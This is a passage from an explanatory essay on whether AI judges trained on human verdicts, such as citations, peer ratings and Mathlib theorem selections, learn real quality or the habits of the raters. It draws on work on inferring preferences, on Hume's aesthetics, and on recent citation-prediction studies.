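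The judge also can't learn from the disagreement which community to trust. The communities differ by 3 points on A and agree on B, but subtracting one set of scores from the other leaves only the difference in their habits, because the true quality cancels out. The scores fit just as well if A's true quality is 8 and the second community undervalues it by 3.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

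Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI observes what a person does and infers a reward function, a numerical measure of what the person wants. They describe the person by a reward function R, which plays the role of quality, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, mistakes and biases. The result is the policy π, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π.

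Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation (the person's policy), so watching the person for longer would teach it nothing. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output the same policy whatever reward function it receives. A chess master's games are therefore compatible with wanting to win and with wanting to lose. An AI that acts on a guess about the reward function risks a large loss, because whatever it does, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half as large as the worst loss possible.

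Results like this usually stop mattering once you prefer simple explanations to complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and found that it doesn't help here. In the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits a person, running the planner on the reward function gives the person's policy. A few more lines of code can turn that policy into a useless explanation, such as that the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way, or that at every moment they want to do exactly what they are doing. Each of these explanations is longer than the simplest pair by at most a small constant, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly.

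They then apply the same reasoning to the correct explanation. If you reverse the sign of the reward function, and also reverse what the planner does with it, the behaviour stays the same. Someone who wants to win at chess and plays well makes the same moves as someone who wants to lose but picks the moves least likely to lose. The two explanations have nearly the same length, so choosing the simpler one can't tell you whether a person wants something or its exact opposite. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

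The simplest account of the raters in the additive model is that they have no habits. Under this account, shown in the second row of the table above, the worse theorem ranks first.

In one part of their argument, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any explanation people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than the useless ones. Their support for this is informal. A reasonable explanation would have to specify how strong each bias is, for example why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and philosophers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

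A critic replied that none of this shows that the reasonable explanation is longer than the simplest one. Perhaps the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour is to write down their real aims and how they really pursue them. The useless explanations would then be slightly longer, since they have to contain the real one. The critic added that the same argument would prevent physicists from finding the laws of nature, because "whatever happened was bound to happen" also fits every observation. Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict events, which corresponds to working out the policy. He said prediction doesn't require the further step of dividing the policy into aims and biases. The critic didn't accept this, since physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions.

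The critic seems right that the conjecture is unproven, but the result about opposite aims doesn't depend on it. Simplicity would favour the correct explanation over its mirror image by a few bits at best, and it might favour the mirror image instead.

Another participant in that discussion suggested using what people say about themselves, such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising now". Armstrong replied that such a remark is just more behaviour, and that somebody has to assume it is sincere and accurate before it can count as evidence. Similarly, a mathematician's admission of being too easily impressed by famous names is useful if you trust it, but you can't work out from the verdicts whether you should.

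Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs what they call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The paper mentions one promising attempt to give them to a machine, in which a flexible model of the planner starts out nearly rational and then adapts to fit a person with systematic biases.

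The paper also considers examining a person's reasoning to identify their aims. For example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat, though Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have decided from his manner that he has the better hand. These opposite aims lead to the same action, but anyone who could follow her reasoning step by step could tell them apart. For a domain-restricted AI, this is the worst remedy, because a step-by-step account of how raters think models humans in far more detail than a table of their verdicts does.

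The theorem is less discouraging for engineering than for human preferences in general, because it assumes that behaviour is the only evidence available. That may be nearly true when an AI is trying to learn what somebody wants from life, but engineers can also load a beam until it breaks, which gives them evidence of its strength that doesn't depend on reviewers' judgments.

### Reading preferences from what people have left behind

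People leave evidence of what they value in their surroundings as well as in their verdicts. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a robot can learn what people want by looking at a room, because they have already arranged it to suit themselves. Kumar and Garrabrant cite this work when they warn that even abstract tasks leak information about people.

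The method works backwards from a single snapshot. A person called Alice has been acting in a room for some time, and the robot sees only the state she leaves behind, s₀. It considers many possible reward functions, each defined by a set of weights θ on features such as the number of broken vases. For each θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = the sum, over every history ending in s₀, of the probability of that history if Alice has weights θ

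It then picks the θ that makes s₀ most probable. If Alice didn't care about vases, she would probably have walked through one by now, so an intact vase is evidence that she cares. The robot learns little from a carpet, which would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it.

To calculate those probabilities, the robot needs a model of Alice. Shah and colleagues assume that she is noisily rational, meaning that the probability of each action grows exponentially with how well it serves her aims. They also assume that the robot knows how the room works and is given a handwritten list of features. They call both of these further assumptions unrealistic.

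They tested the method in small grid worlds and compared it with simpler rules, such as penalizing any change to the room:

- **Vase.** Told only to reach a door, the robot walked around a vase that stood in its way.
- **Toy train.** The robot avoided stepping on a moving train. Under the rule against change, it broke the train immediately, to keep it from moving.
- **Apples.** With no instructions at all, the robot saw two apples in a basket and began picking more.
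- **Batteries.** One battery was missing and a toy train was running. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and gave it the remaining battery.
- **Distant vase.** The robot broke a vase that was nowhere near Alice's route. She had never had a chance to break it, so its being intact said nothing about what she wanted.

In the distant-vase test, the rule against change did better than the method. The method also succeeded when the robot was unsure where Alice had started, because it then considered routes that would have taken her past the vase.

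The robot draws different conclusions about Alice's preferences from the same room, depending on what it assumes about her. If it believes she has been working for a hundred steps and sees only two apples in the basket, it infers that she can't care much for apples. If it believes she had little time, it infers that she likes them. This is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

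With two options, the assumption of noisy rationality gives the same formula that is used to train a judge on pairwise verdicts. Anyone who reads the judge's score as a measure of quality is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that raters choose according to quality, with some random error but no influence from habit. In the example above, that assumption is false. Shah and colleagues' method would have the same problem with a library of theorems. If the maintainers had accepted a lemma because a friend wrote it, a robot that assumed they were noisily rational would conclude that the lemma was good.

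Later work made the method more powerful but still assumed that whoever produced the observed state was noisily rational. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) applied it to simulated robots with continuous movements, where nobody can list every possible history. The system learns to run the simulation in reverse. From a single snapshot of a two-legged simulated "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, it can infer how the cheetah must have moved to get there and then reproduce the skill. One snapshot holds too little information to show which features matter. If the system tried to learn the features from the snapshot, it would probably conclude that this exact state is good and every other state worthless, so it learns them separately, from data about how the environment behaves. In the paper's own example, the method can't recover how clean Bob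 would like his room to be when the room is a mess because he is too busy to tidy it.

A related paper, *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020), reports evidence that agents trained among simulated humans pick up those humans' preferences without being told to, while agents trained in worlds without humans do not. The evidence comes only from simulated people. If it holds more widely, it supports keeping people out of the training environment, but that isn't possible when training on a valuation record, which consists of people's choices.

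### Whether quality exists apart from the people who judge it

The additive model is based on the assumption that quality is separate from people's opinion of it. A philosopher might object that there is no separate q, because for a theorem to be important may just mean that competent mathematicians would find it important.

Philosophers call properties of this kind response-dependent, and colour is the usual example. According to the abstract of *Response-Dependence*, many have found it plausible that colours are dispositions to cause certain visual experiences in normal observers under suitable conditions, and philosophers have suggested much the same for values. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) explains, for the case of moral wrongness, that a full account has to specify which beings' responses count and under what conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's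 *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes Crispin Wright's version, in which the judgments of a suitable subject determine the facts about whether an object has such a quality.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume made the best-known attempt to separate beauty from the habits of the people who judge it, in *Of the Standard of Taste*. He held that beauty exists in the mind of the perceiver, but he denied that all opinions about it are equally good. His examples of unreliable judges were a man with a fever judging flavours and a man with jaundice judging colours. He defined the standard of taste as the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, fine perception, practice, wide experience of comparison and no prejudice.

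Hume's account changes what q means, but the model still holds. Let q(x) be the score that suitable raters would give in suitable conditions, and b(x) the difference between that and the score actual raters give. If unprejudiced experts would score A at 6, the extra 2 points that actual raters give for a famous author are still a habit. Hume's account is a stronger objection to using outside measurement as a remedy. If suitable raters' responses determine quality, then checking whether a measurement tracks quality requires finding some suitable raters, which means investigating people.

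Some kinds of quality don't depend on people's responses in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* quotes Hume's observation that a building that looks as though it might topple is ugly even when we know it is solid. Its solidity, unlike its ugliness, doesn't depend on how people see it. The objection therefore applies more to the importance of a theorem than to the strength of a bracket.

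Hume also described a kind of outside measurement, in a story he took from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When someone empties the cask, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume thought that the two men's taste would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, but that convincing anyone of it would have been much harder.

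Where no physical evidence like the key could settle a dispute, Hume relied on time and distance. Prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, but Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later still pleased them in Paris and London. This amounts to averaging over communities with different habits, and it too can't remove a habit that all of them share. Hume had less faith in learned opinion. He thought nothing "more liable to the revolutions of chance and fashion" than the supposed decisions of science, which is a reason to doubt that an AI can learn quality from a few decades of citations.

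A good reply to the objection is that a machine can often detect a property from features of the object, even if people's responses determine that property. A colour meter measures how much light a paint sample reflects at different wavelengths and combines the results using fixed weights. The weights are based on how human eyes work, but the meter contains no theory of vision and nothing that represents an observer. Similarly, even if theorems are important only because mathematicians care about their generality and consequences, a judge might recognise important theorems by those features, and it would then carry information about people without representing them.

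A colour meter is easy to calibrate because people broadly agree on what counts as a healthy eye in daylight, but they don't agree on who is an unprejudiced judge of mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with Hume's "true critics". Identifying them by their approval of the best art is circular if the best art is identified by their approval. Identifying them by their good sense and lack of prejudice requires further judgments about who has those qualities. Hume replied that these are at least questions of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. But the facts are about people, and a judge calibrated on whatever verdicts are available will detect q + b, just as a colour meter calibrated by people in tinted glasses will consistently give the wrong colour.

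The reply is also weaker for things unlike anything the raters have seen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume recognized that the next example we meet may break any established link between an object's features and people's feelings about it. A generator that searches for high scores is likely to produce unusual examples. For instance, generality may be a good sign of quality in theorems that people wrote but a poor one when a machine has aimed for generality. Predicting what competent mathematicians would say about a new kind of theorem might then require a model of how they think.

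Some qualities depend on a particular audience. Hume said that a critic judging a speech from another age must put himself in the position of its original audience. A judge of control panels would have to do something similar, because a good panel is one that a tired operator won't misread. The right height for a door is easier to judge, because a judge can store it as a single number, as the thermostat stores a temperature.

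Finally, competent raters may disagree without any of them being at fault. Hume observed that a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and he thought it pointless to look for a standard that would settle such differences. The two communities that scored theorem A at 8 and at 5 might differ in this way if only one of them works in a field that needs the theorem. Neither score would then reflect a habit that needs correcting. The average of 6.5 would suit neither community, and somebody would have to decide whose purposes the judge should serve.

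## What is learned from citations

Nearly every scientific paper cites earlier work that its authors chose to mention, and together these citations form an enormous record of what researchers value. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used this record to train a judge model, then used that model to train another to generate research ideas. Both began as general language models, so neither is a domain-restricted AI.

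By scientific taste, Tong and colleagues mean the ability to recognise and propose ideas with long-term impact. They define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can expect in all future years:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here c₁(p) is the number of new citations paper p receives in its first year, c₂(p) the number in its second, and so on. The definition draws on Hume's standard of taste, but Hume required critics to be free of prejudice, whereas anyone who publishes a paper can cite. The definition also assumes an answer to the question that matters here, because under it, a judge that predicted citations perfectly would have perfect judgment, whatever had caused the citations.

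### Training a judge on pairs of papers

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers posted to the online archive arXiv by the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and kept a pair only if the difference in citations was at least eight and at least 30 per cent of the higher count. This gave them 720,341 pairs, about 83 per cent of them in physics. The judge's input is each paper's title, abstract and publication date, without the authors, their institutions or the journal.

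This judge writes out some reasoning and then names paper A or paper B, whereas the judges described earlier assign each item a number. In training, it writes eight answers for each pair. An answer scores 1 if it names the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the judge more likely to write answers like those that scored above the average of the eight. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the judge learns almost nothing from that pair.

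In testing, the judge sees every pair twice, with the order of the papers swapped, and gets credit only if it picks the right paper both times. A model that tossed a coin each time would score 25 per cent, and one that always picked the first paper would score zero. These are the scores of the largest Qwen3 model they trained, which has 30 billion parameters:

| Test | Pairs | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
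|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, all fields | 1,000 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Main test, judge trained on computer science alone | 1,000 | 69.7 | 76.4 |
| Biology papers from another archive | 160 | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Peer-review scores | 611 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1 | 86.3 |

GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model from OpenAI, scored 81.6 per cent on the main test without any of this training. With 1,000 pairs, the sampling error in each score is about 1.2 points, so GPT-5.4 and the judge are effectively level. The judge did better in mathematics and physics, and GPT-5.4 did better in computer science. According to the project page for *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, the judge beat two other general models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Specialised training therefore let a fairly small model match much stronger ones, but those models could already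 predict citations well.

Part of the improvement may be in consistency rather than taste. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 5.3 per cent before training, far below chance, so it must usually have picked by position. Training on computer science alone raised its score to 55.2 per cent across all fields, and most of that gain probably came from learning to give the same answer in both orders. The 30-billion-parameter model had less room to become more consistent, but its results don't separate gains in consistency from gains in taste either.

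### Quality or the community

On one reading, the judge learned what makes a paper good. Its scores improved on papers published after its training data ended, and by about as much on papers that appeared after the base model's release and so could not have been in that model's training data. Training on computer science alone raised its accuracy from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent in physics and from 79.9 to 83.3 per cent in mathematics. Fashions differ between these fields, so what carried over is more likely to be something they share, such as a preference for general results over special cases.

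Tong and colleagues also tested two explanations that would count against this reading. One is that the judge recognises work from famous people or places. To test this, they collected 541 pairs of papers from the same three months and subfield, with the same computer scientist as an author of both. The other is that the judge has learned which topics are popular. To test this, they collected 245 pairs with closely matching subject matter, measured by a program that turns each abstract into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The judge and a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version both improved on both sets, by 8.3 to 11.8 points.

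These results rule out the simplest versions of both explanations. But neither set of pairs holds both the authors' standing and the topic's popularity constant. Two papers that share one author can differ greatly in their other authors' standing and in how popular their topics are, and two papers matched by topic can come from a famous laboratory and an obscure one. An abstract can also reveal where a paper comes from without naming anyone, for example by announcing a new version of a well-known product.

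The judge's printed reasoning includes such a case, in a pair that set a framework for extracting information from text against Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models. Under the heading "Institutional and Brand Influence", the judge wrote that people widely cite reports from Google DeepMind even when they aren't research papers in the usual sense. It correctly picked the Gemini report. In another pair, it favoured a music generator partly because of OpenAI's reputation. Elsewhere it discussed "citation momentum" and favoured a paper that had come out a week before the other one.

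On the other reading, the judge learned how a community behaves. It correctly ranked a report on training a language model above a paper with computer-checked proofs about a method for learning trajectories. It described the second paper as rigorous and valuable, but predicted that fewer people would care about it. Tong and colleagues praise it for following broad interest "rather than overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". A domain-restricted AI that ranked papers this way would predict citations well but might neglect the work its builders most wanted.

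Still, audience size is a fact about people that also bears on usefulness. Another pair contained a method for filling in sparse 3D scans and Open3D, a software library for handling 3D data. The judge chose Open3D because researchers in several fields use it. Many of its citations show only that somebody used it, which is close to what a builder would want to know. In the additive model of quality plus rater habits, a citation from a user of the software belongs mainly to quality and one from an author who wants to mention a famous name belongs to habit, but the citation count adds the two together.

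The tests on other records don't show which reading is right. Predicting peer reviewers' scores looks like evidence that the model learned quality, because reviewers usually score a paper before it has many citations, but reviewers and citing authors are largely the same people and may have the same habits. The pairs in this test were also easy, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The online attention score counts mentions in news, social media, blogs, patents and policy documents, and Tong and colleagues say it doesn't measure scientific quality. Improvement on this score favours the community reading, though good papers may also attract attention.

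Separating the readings requires pairs of papers on which an outside measure of quality disagrees with the citation count. One could match heavily cited experiments that failed to replicate in other laboratories with less cited experiments that did replicate. A judge that had learned quality should prefer the replicated paper more often than expected from its training labels. Tong and colleagues report no such test.

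The evidence about human modelling is a little clearer. Any citation judge has a model of humans in the prediction sense. The printed reasoning suggests that this judge also has one in the rater sense, in which something that represents the raters affects the judge's output. When asked about papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the judge first listed qualities valued at that conference, such as theoretical depth and relevance to neural networks, and then compared the papers on those points. For citations, it listed different criteria. If the lists affect its answers, the judge uses information about whose verdict it is predicting.

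The judge's written reasoning may not affect its answers, because training rewarded only the final letter. In one published failure, the smaller judge argued at length that people would cite an overview of YOLOv11, a popular image-recognition system, more than a new benchmark. It was right, but it chose the benchmark when the order of the two papers was reversed. The order probably affected its answer more than the argument did. One could test this directly by altering the judge's list of what the raters value, letting it continue from there, and seeing how often its choice changes.

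There is less evidence for the psychology sense, which requires predictions about people outside the training domain. The online attention test goes slightly beyond that domain, because it involves journalists and social media users rather than researchers. But they are still reacting to scientific papers, and nobody tested whether citation training improved the judge's predictions about anything else.

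### A generator trained to please the judge

Tong and colleagues used the smaller judge as the reward for their generator. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up, also as a title and abstract. In training, it writes eight proposals for each paper, and the judge compares every proposal with every other, which takes 28 comparisons. A proposal's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

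The trained generator and its base model each proposed a follow-up to each of 200 papers. Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on each pair of proposals, and the trained generator won 81.5 per cent of the time. A generator rewarded by a judge that had not been trained on citations won 73.0 per cent of the time. Measured from the 50 per cent of an even match, the untrained judge's rewards produced 23 of the 31.5 points of improvement, or almost three quarters. For papers from later months, the figures were 83.0 and 70.5 per cent. Citation training seems to have helped, but most of the improvement came from rewarding the generator for proposals that an ordinary language model already predicted people would cite.

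The evaluation is weaker than the win rates suggest. The three evaluators were asked which paper had the higher citation count, the same question the judge answered during training. On real papers from the benchmark, their majority vote was right 84.4 per cent of the time. But the proposals are not real papers, and the example abstracts describe experiments that never took place. One claims that its method recovers correct answers that were previously out of reach, and Gemini's reasons for preferring that proposal included that it was "better-branded". Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no human expert rated the proposals and nobody carried them out, so the win rate mainly shows that the generator learned to write proposals that other citation predictors rate highly.

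### What moves citations besides content

Citations attract more citations, which researchers call the Matthew effect. Scientists notice and cite papers that others have already cited or that come from well-known people, so a paper with some early luck can pull ahead of an equally good one. Matching papers by field and date doesn't remove this effect. It may be worse in pairs chosen for a large gap in citations, because early luck helps create such gaps.

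In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object to Tong and colleagues' use of citations as a record of how people judge ideas. Citations build up over years, depend on journal prestige and authors' networks, and aren't visible to reviewers deciding whether an idea deserves attention. Gong and colleagues instead trained their judges on the standing of the journal that published each paper, which records an earlier decision. This avoids the later accumulation of citations, but it means the judges learn journal prestige.

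Prestige may have less influence on people rating a paper than on people deciding what to cite. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) analysed experts' ratings of published papers. Differences between the raters accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation in scores, while the paper and its journal together accounted for about 15 per cent. A rater who is simply generous or harsh adds only noise. The raters' shared tendency to favour prestigious journals was small, as a measure of journal prestige explained only 0.6 per cent of the variation. But raters have already found the paper, and much of prestige's effect on citations may come from affecting which papers people find.

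When citations are counted also matters. Suppose one paper receives 40 citations in its first year and none afterwards, while another receives five every year. The second overtakes the first in its ninth year. Under Tong and colleagues' definition of impact, the second paper is better, but a count taken before the ninth year would not label it as better. Their test on 2025 papers used citation counts from July 2026, when even the oldest papers had been out for only about a year and a half. They list delayed recognition as a limitation.

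Early citation counts are especially likely to undervalue unfamiliar ideas. When a paper opens a new question, few people are working on it yet, so few later papers could cite it. *ForeCite* (Hull and Bihlo, 2025) gives the example of Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computability, which laid foundations for computer science. According to *ForeCite*, Turing's paper went almost uncited for decades, and an automatic filter based on predicted citations would surely have rejected it. A judge trained on early counts would learn to give papers like Turing's low scores, and a generator trained against that judge would learn not to write them. For a system meant to produce powerful new technology, that may be a worse fault than favoring famous names.

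### Whether predictors learn status and style

Hull and Bihlo trained language models to predict the monthly citation rate of biomedical papers from their text. They had more than 900,000 papers and used up to 16 per cent of them at a time. Their best model's predictions correlated at 0.844 with the real rates, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Unlike Tong and colleagues' judge, the models read whole articles, including details such as the journal's name when available.

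Hull and Bihlo measured how sensitive the predicted rate was to each word in a sample of papers. Titles and abstracts mattered most. Empty phrases such as "In this article we" lowered the prediction, while words such as "additionally" and "moreover" often raised it. The models made little consistent use of journal names, and they used authors' names consistently only for the most prominent authors. There were therefore signs that the models used style and, for a few people, status. When Hull and Bihlo removed the titles or the abstracts before training, the correlation fell by no more than 0.01, so the models could evidently find much the same information elsewhere in the article.

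One of their smaller models was also less accurate on later papers. Its correlation was 0.713 on papers from just after its training data ended and 0.511 when the test included papers up to spring 2025. The model may have learned fashions that then changed, but the newest papers had also had very little time to collect citations, which makes their rates harder for any model to predict. The score of Tong and colleagues' judge fell less, from 83.4 per cent on papers from early 2025 to 81.4 per cent on papers from the last months of that year.

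Gong and colleagues hid more from their judges, reducing each article to a short pitch that gave its research question and theoretical framing but not its methods, results, authors or journal. The judges placed each pitch in one of four journal tiers, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Across eight social sciences, the best judge in each field scored between 55.0 and 85.5 per cent. In management research, the best judge scored 59.2 per cent, while the majority vote of 48 journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6 per cent of the time, excluding ties.

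Oddly, a model can predict a field's verdicts better than the people who help make them. One explanation is that the model learned quality from thousands of noisy decisions, so it is less affected by the inconsistency of individual editors. The trained models in the study agreed with one another fairly well, while the human raters barely agreed. The other explanation is that journals have characteristic subjects, so a model can recognise the kind of question leading journals publish without knowing whether a given example is good. Gong and colleagues argue against explanations based on surface cues on the grounds that three different models did well and badly in much the same fields. But the models learned from the same data, so they could show the same pattern because they all learned the same subject cues.

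Other researchers have tried to correct for prestige directly. *From Newborn to Impact* (2025) describes a citation predictor that represents authors, journals and topics as a changing network, with a training method meant to stop it from fitting high-prestige papers at the expense of others. This may well make its predictions fairer, but it works against the domain restriction because the predictor needs an explicit representation of authors to make the correction.

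### What the judge knew before it saw a citation

All of these judges started as language models that had already learned from large amounts of human writing, a stage called pretraining. That text includes biographies, arguments, gossip about universities and advice on getting published. If a finished judge contains a model of the scientific community, it may have learned it from the citations or from pretraining. This confounds any attempt to use these experiments to decide whether citation records violate the restriction.

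Pretrained models have learned something about academic status. *Prestige over merit* (2025) tested a language model as a peer reviewer by attaching different authors and institutions to identical manuscripts. The model gave lower quality scores in every field to manuscripts from low-prestige institutions, although the effect on its recommendations to reject was small and statistically fragile. When given invented CVs, it also made predictions about tenure and research impact that were strongly linked to prestige. Some of these predictions exaggerated real patterns and others reversed them. A model that makes such predictions represents people before anyone trains it to judge papers.

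In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that pretrained models also largely favour the same papers. They gave eleven models from three companies random sets of 30 papers, taken from 120 real ones on a single machine-learning topic, and let each model cite at most ten. The researchers kept the titles and abstracts but invented the author names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. The twelve most cited papers received between 23.3 and 30.2 per cent of the citations, depending on the model, compared with the 15.6 per cent expected if the models had chosen at random. In a test using controlled rewrites of the papers, about 90 per cent of one model's preferences followed the papers' content rather than their wording.

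Eight human experts chose from the same sets and showed no comparable shared preference. If the models were simply recognising quality that any competent reader can see in an abstract, the experts should have shown some of the same preference. But the human sample was small, and one person did 41 of the 53 exercises. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models had absorbed an existing consensus about what to cite or had arrived at similar ideas of what a citable paper looks like. The best mixture of models still kept 55 per cent of the excess concentration, so models from different companies can't replace the second community of raters that might reveal the habits of the first.

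Tong and colleagues' tests on papers newer than their base models address only part of the confound. They show that the judge wasn't just recalling those papers, but it can still recall older ones, and in the Open3D example it stated that the library had over 10,000 citations. More importantly, a model that has never seen a paper can still have learned which laboratories are famous and which subjects are in fashion. Citation training also left the 30-billion-parameter model's scores on five general tests almost unchanged. This fits the idea that training mostly taught it to apply what it had already learned, although none of those tests measures knowledge of the scientific community.

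Hull and Bihlo came closest to removing the confound. They took a model with about 1.2 billion parameters, reset its parameters to random values to erase its pretraining, and trained it on citations alone. Its predictions correlated less with real citation rates than the pretrained model's did. The difference in correlation was 0.617 at first and 0.313 with more data. If those figures belong to their smallest and largest training sets, the reset model's correlation rose from about 0.06 to about 0.47. So a model can learn a good deal about citations without pretraining, but far less than with it.

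That comparison can't show what kind of knowledge was missing, because resetting the model erased its English along with everything it had learned about people. The model then had to learn English again from articles that people wrote, many of them about patients and some with the authors' names attached.

A better experiment would train two new models of the same size, one on ordinary text and the other only on scientific text. The scientific text would be filtered to remove names, institutions, acknowledgements and any discussion of how people received earlier work. The experimenters would then train one copy of each model on real citation pairs and another copy on the same pairs with the winner chosen by coin toss. They would also give both models a task that involves no human judgment, such as matching abstracts to equations from the same paper, to check that the filtered model could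 read well enough.

To compare the copies, the experimenters would need to measure what each one represents as well as its accuracy. They could train a simple classifier on each copy's internal activity to predict something the copy never saw but citing authors may respond to, such as the standing of the authors' institution. The classifier would have some success even on the coin-toss copies, because well-funded laboratories write about different topics from other laboratories. Any additional success on the copies trained on real citations would reflect what those copies had learned from the citations.

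If the filtered model reads well, predicts citations nearly as accurately as the ordinary one, and shows no extra information about institutions, that would be good evidence that a judge can learn from citations without learning about the people behind them, at least as far as institutional standing goes. If the extra information does appear in the filtered model, it must have come from the citations, and starting from cleaner text would not be enough to satisfy a restriction drawn at the rater sense. If the filtered model reads well but predicts citations badly, then much of what looks like scientific taste in the existing judges is probably knowledge about scientists.

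## What is learned from theorem libraries

The citation judges started as language models already trained on a great deal of text about people, so it is hard to say how much of their skill depends on that text. Libraries of formal mathematics allow a cleaner test. Every statement, proof and dependency in them is explicit, so a researcher can describe a theorem with a few numbers and measure how well a simple formula predicts which theorems mathematicians value. Such a formula is short enough to check for quantities that represent people.

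### Who decides what enters a library

Volunteers write Mathlib, the main community library for Lean. Anyone can propose an addition, other contributors comment on it, and a group of maintainers decides whether to accept it. The community publishes guides to style, naming and documentation, and automatic checks enforce parts of them. Reviewers also check whether the result is already in the library, whether it is general enough, and whether others will be able to reuse it. If a lemma is stated for real numbers, for example, they might ask the contributor to prove it for every ordered field.

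A judge trained to tell Mathlib's theorems from other Lean code would probably learn Mathlib's naming conventions first, because they are the easiest difference to detect. Those conventions have very little to do with how useful a theorem is, which depends much more on its generality and reuse.

A judge trained on library membership also gets only positive examples, because Mathlib leaves out the lemmas its maintainers rejected and those nobody thought worth proposing. The missing negative examples could come from rejected proposals or from a machine that writes inferior theorems on purpose. Rejected proposals reveal more about the reviewers because they are full of their remarks.

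Another signal is how many later proofs use a lemma. A program can count these without asking for anyone's opinion, because the library records which results each proof relies on. But a high count may mean only that the lemma is a convenient step. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) cites a network analysis of Mathlib in which usage counts reflected technical utility more than depth.

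Experts' ratings are the most direct signal, but they are scarce. Gangloff describes a survey in which Quaresma and Graziani (2026) asked experts what makes geometry theorems interesting. They identified six dimensions: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance. At least two of these concern people as much as theorems, since surprise depends on what a reader expected, and historical relevance depends on what earlier mathematicians cared about.

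### Predicting which theorems people single out

Gangloff got around the shortage of negative examples by staying inside the library and asking which of its theorems people single out. The study covers 237,115 hand-written theorems from Mathlib and uses three records of human selection:

- **Main results.** The documentation at the top of a file lists the theorem among the file's main results. Contributors write this documentation and maintainers approve it. There are 3,205 such theorems.
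- **Curated lists.** The theorem appears on one of four lists kept alongside Mathlib, which include a list of 100 famous theorems and an undergraduate curriculum.
- **Named results.** A comment attached to the theorem calls it by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". There are 1,684 of these.

The three groups barely overlap. Gangloff describes each theorem by fifteen features that a program can compute as soon as somebody has proved it. They include the length of the statement, the ratio of proof length to statement length, and the dependency height, which is the length of the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem. Another measures how evenly the results it uses are spread over different subfields. The predicted interest of theorem x is a weighted sum of its features:

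I(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w₁₅φ₁₅(x)

Each φ is a feature, expressed as a percentile within the theorem's subfield, and each w is a weight learned from the human selections. To test the formula, Gangloff pairs a theorem that people singled out with one from the same subfield that they didn't, and checks whether the formula scores the first higher. Guessing would succeed half the time. For comparison, a general language model with 32 billion parameters, not trained on these selections, rated each theorem's importance from 0 to 9 without being given its name.

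| Predictor (% of pairs in the right order) | Main results | Curated lists | Named results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by later results | 58.1 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| Proof length ÷ statement length | 68.5 | 66.6 | 69.3 |
| Dependency height | 72.5 | 71.5 | 70.8 |
| All fifteen features | 78.3 | 83.3 | 83.0 |
| Language model, shown the statement | 75.9 | 81.4 | 76.7 |
| Fifteen features and language model | 81.3 | 87.1 | 84.4 |

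The language model improved when its input also included the proof. On a sample of about 24,000 theorems, it then tied with the formula on main results and named results, and beat it by 4.5 points on curated lists.

The formula gives higher scores to theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and rest on a deep chain of results from several subfields. It also favours theorems that differ from earlier ones and state their hypotheses explicitly.

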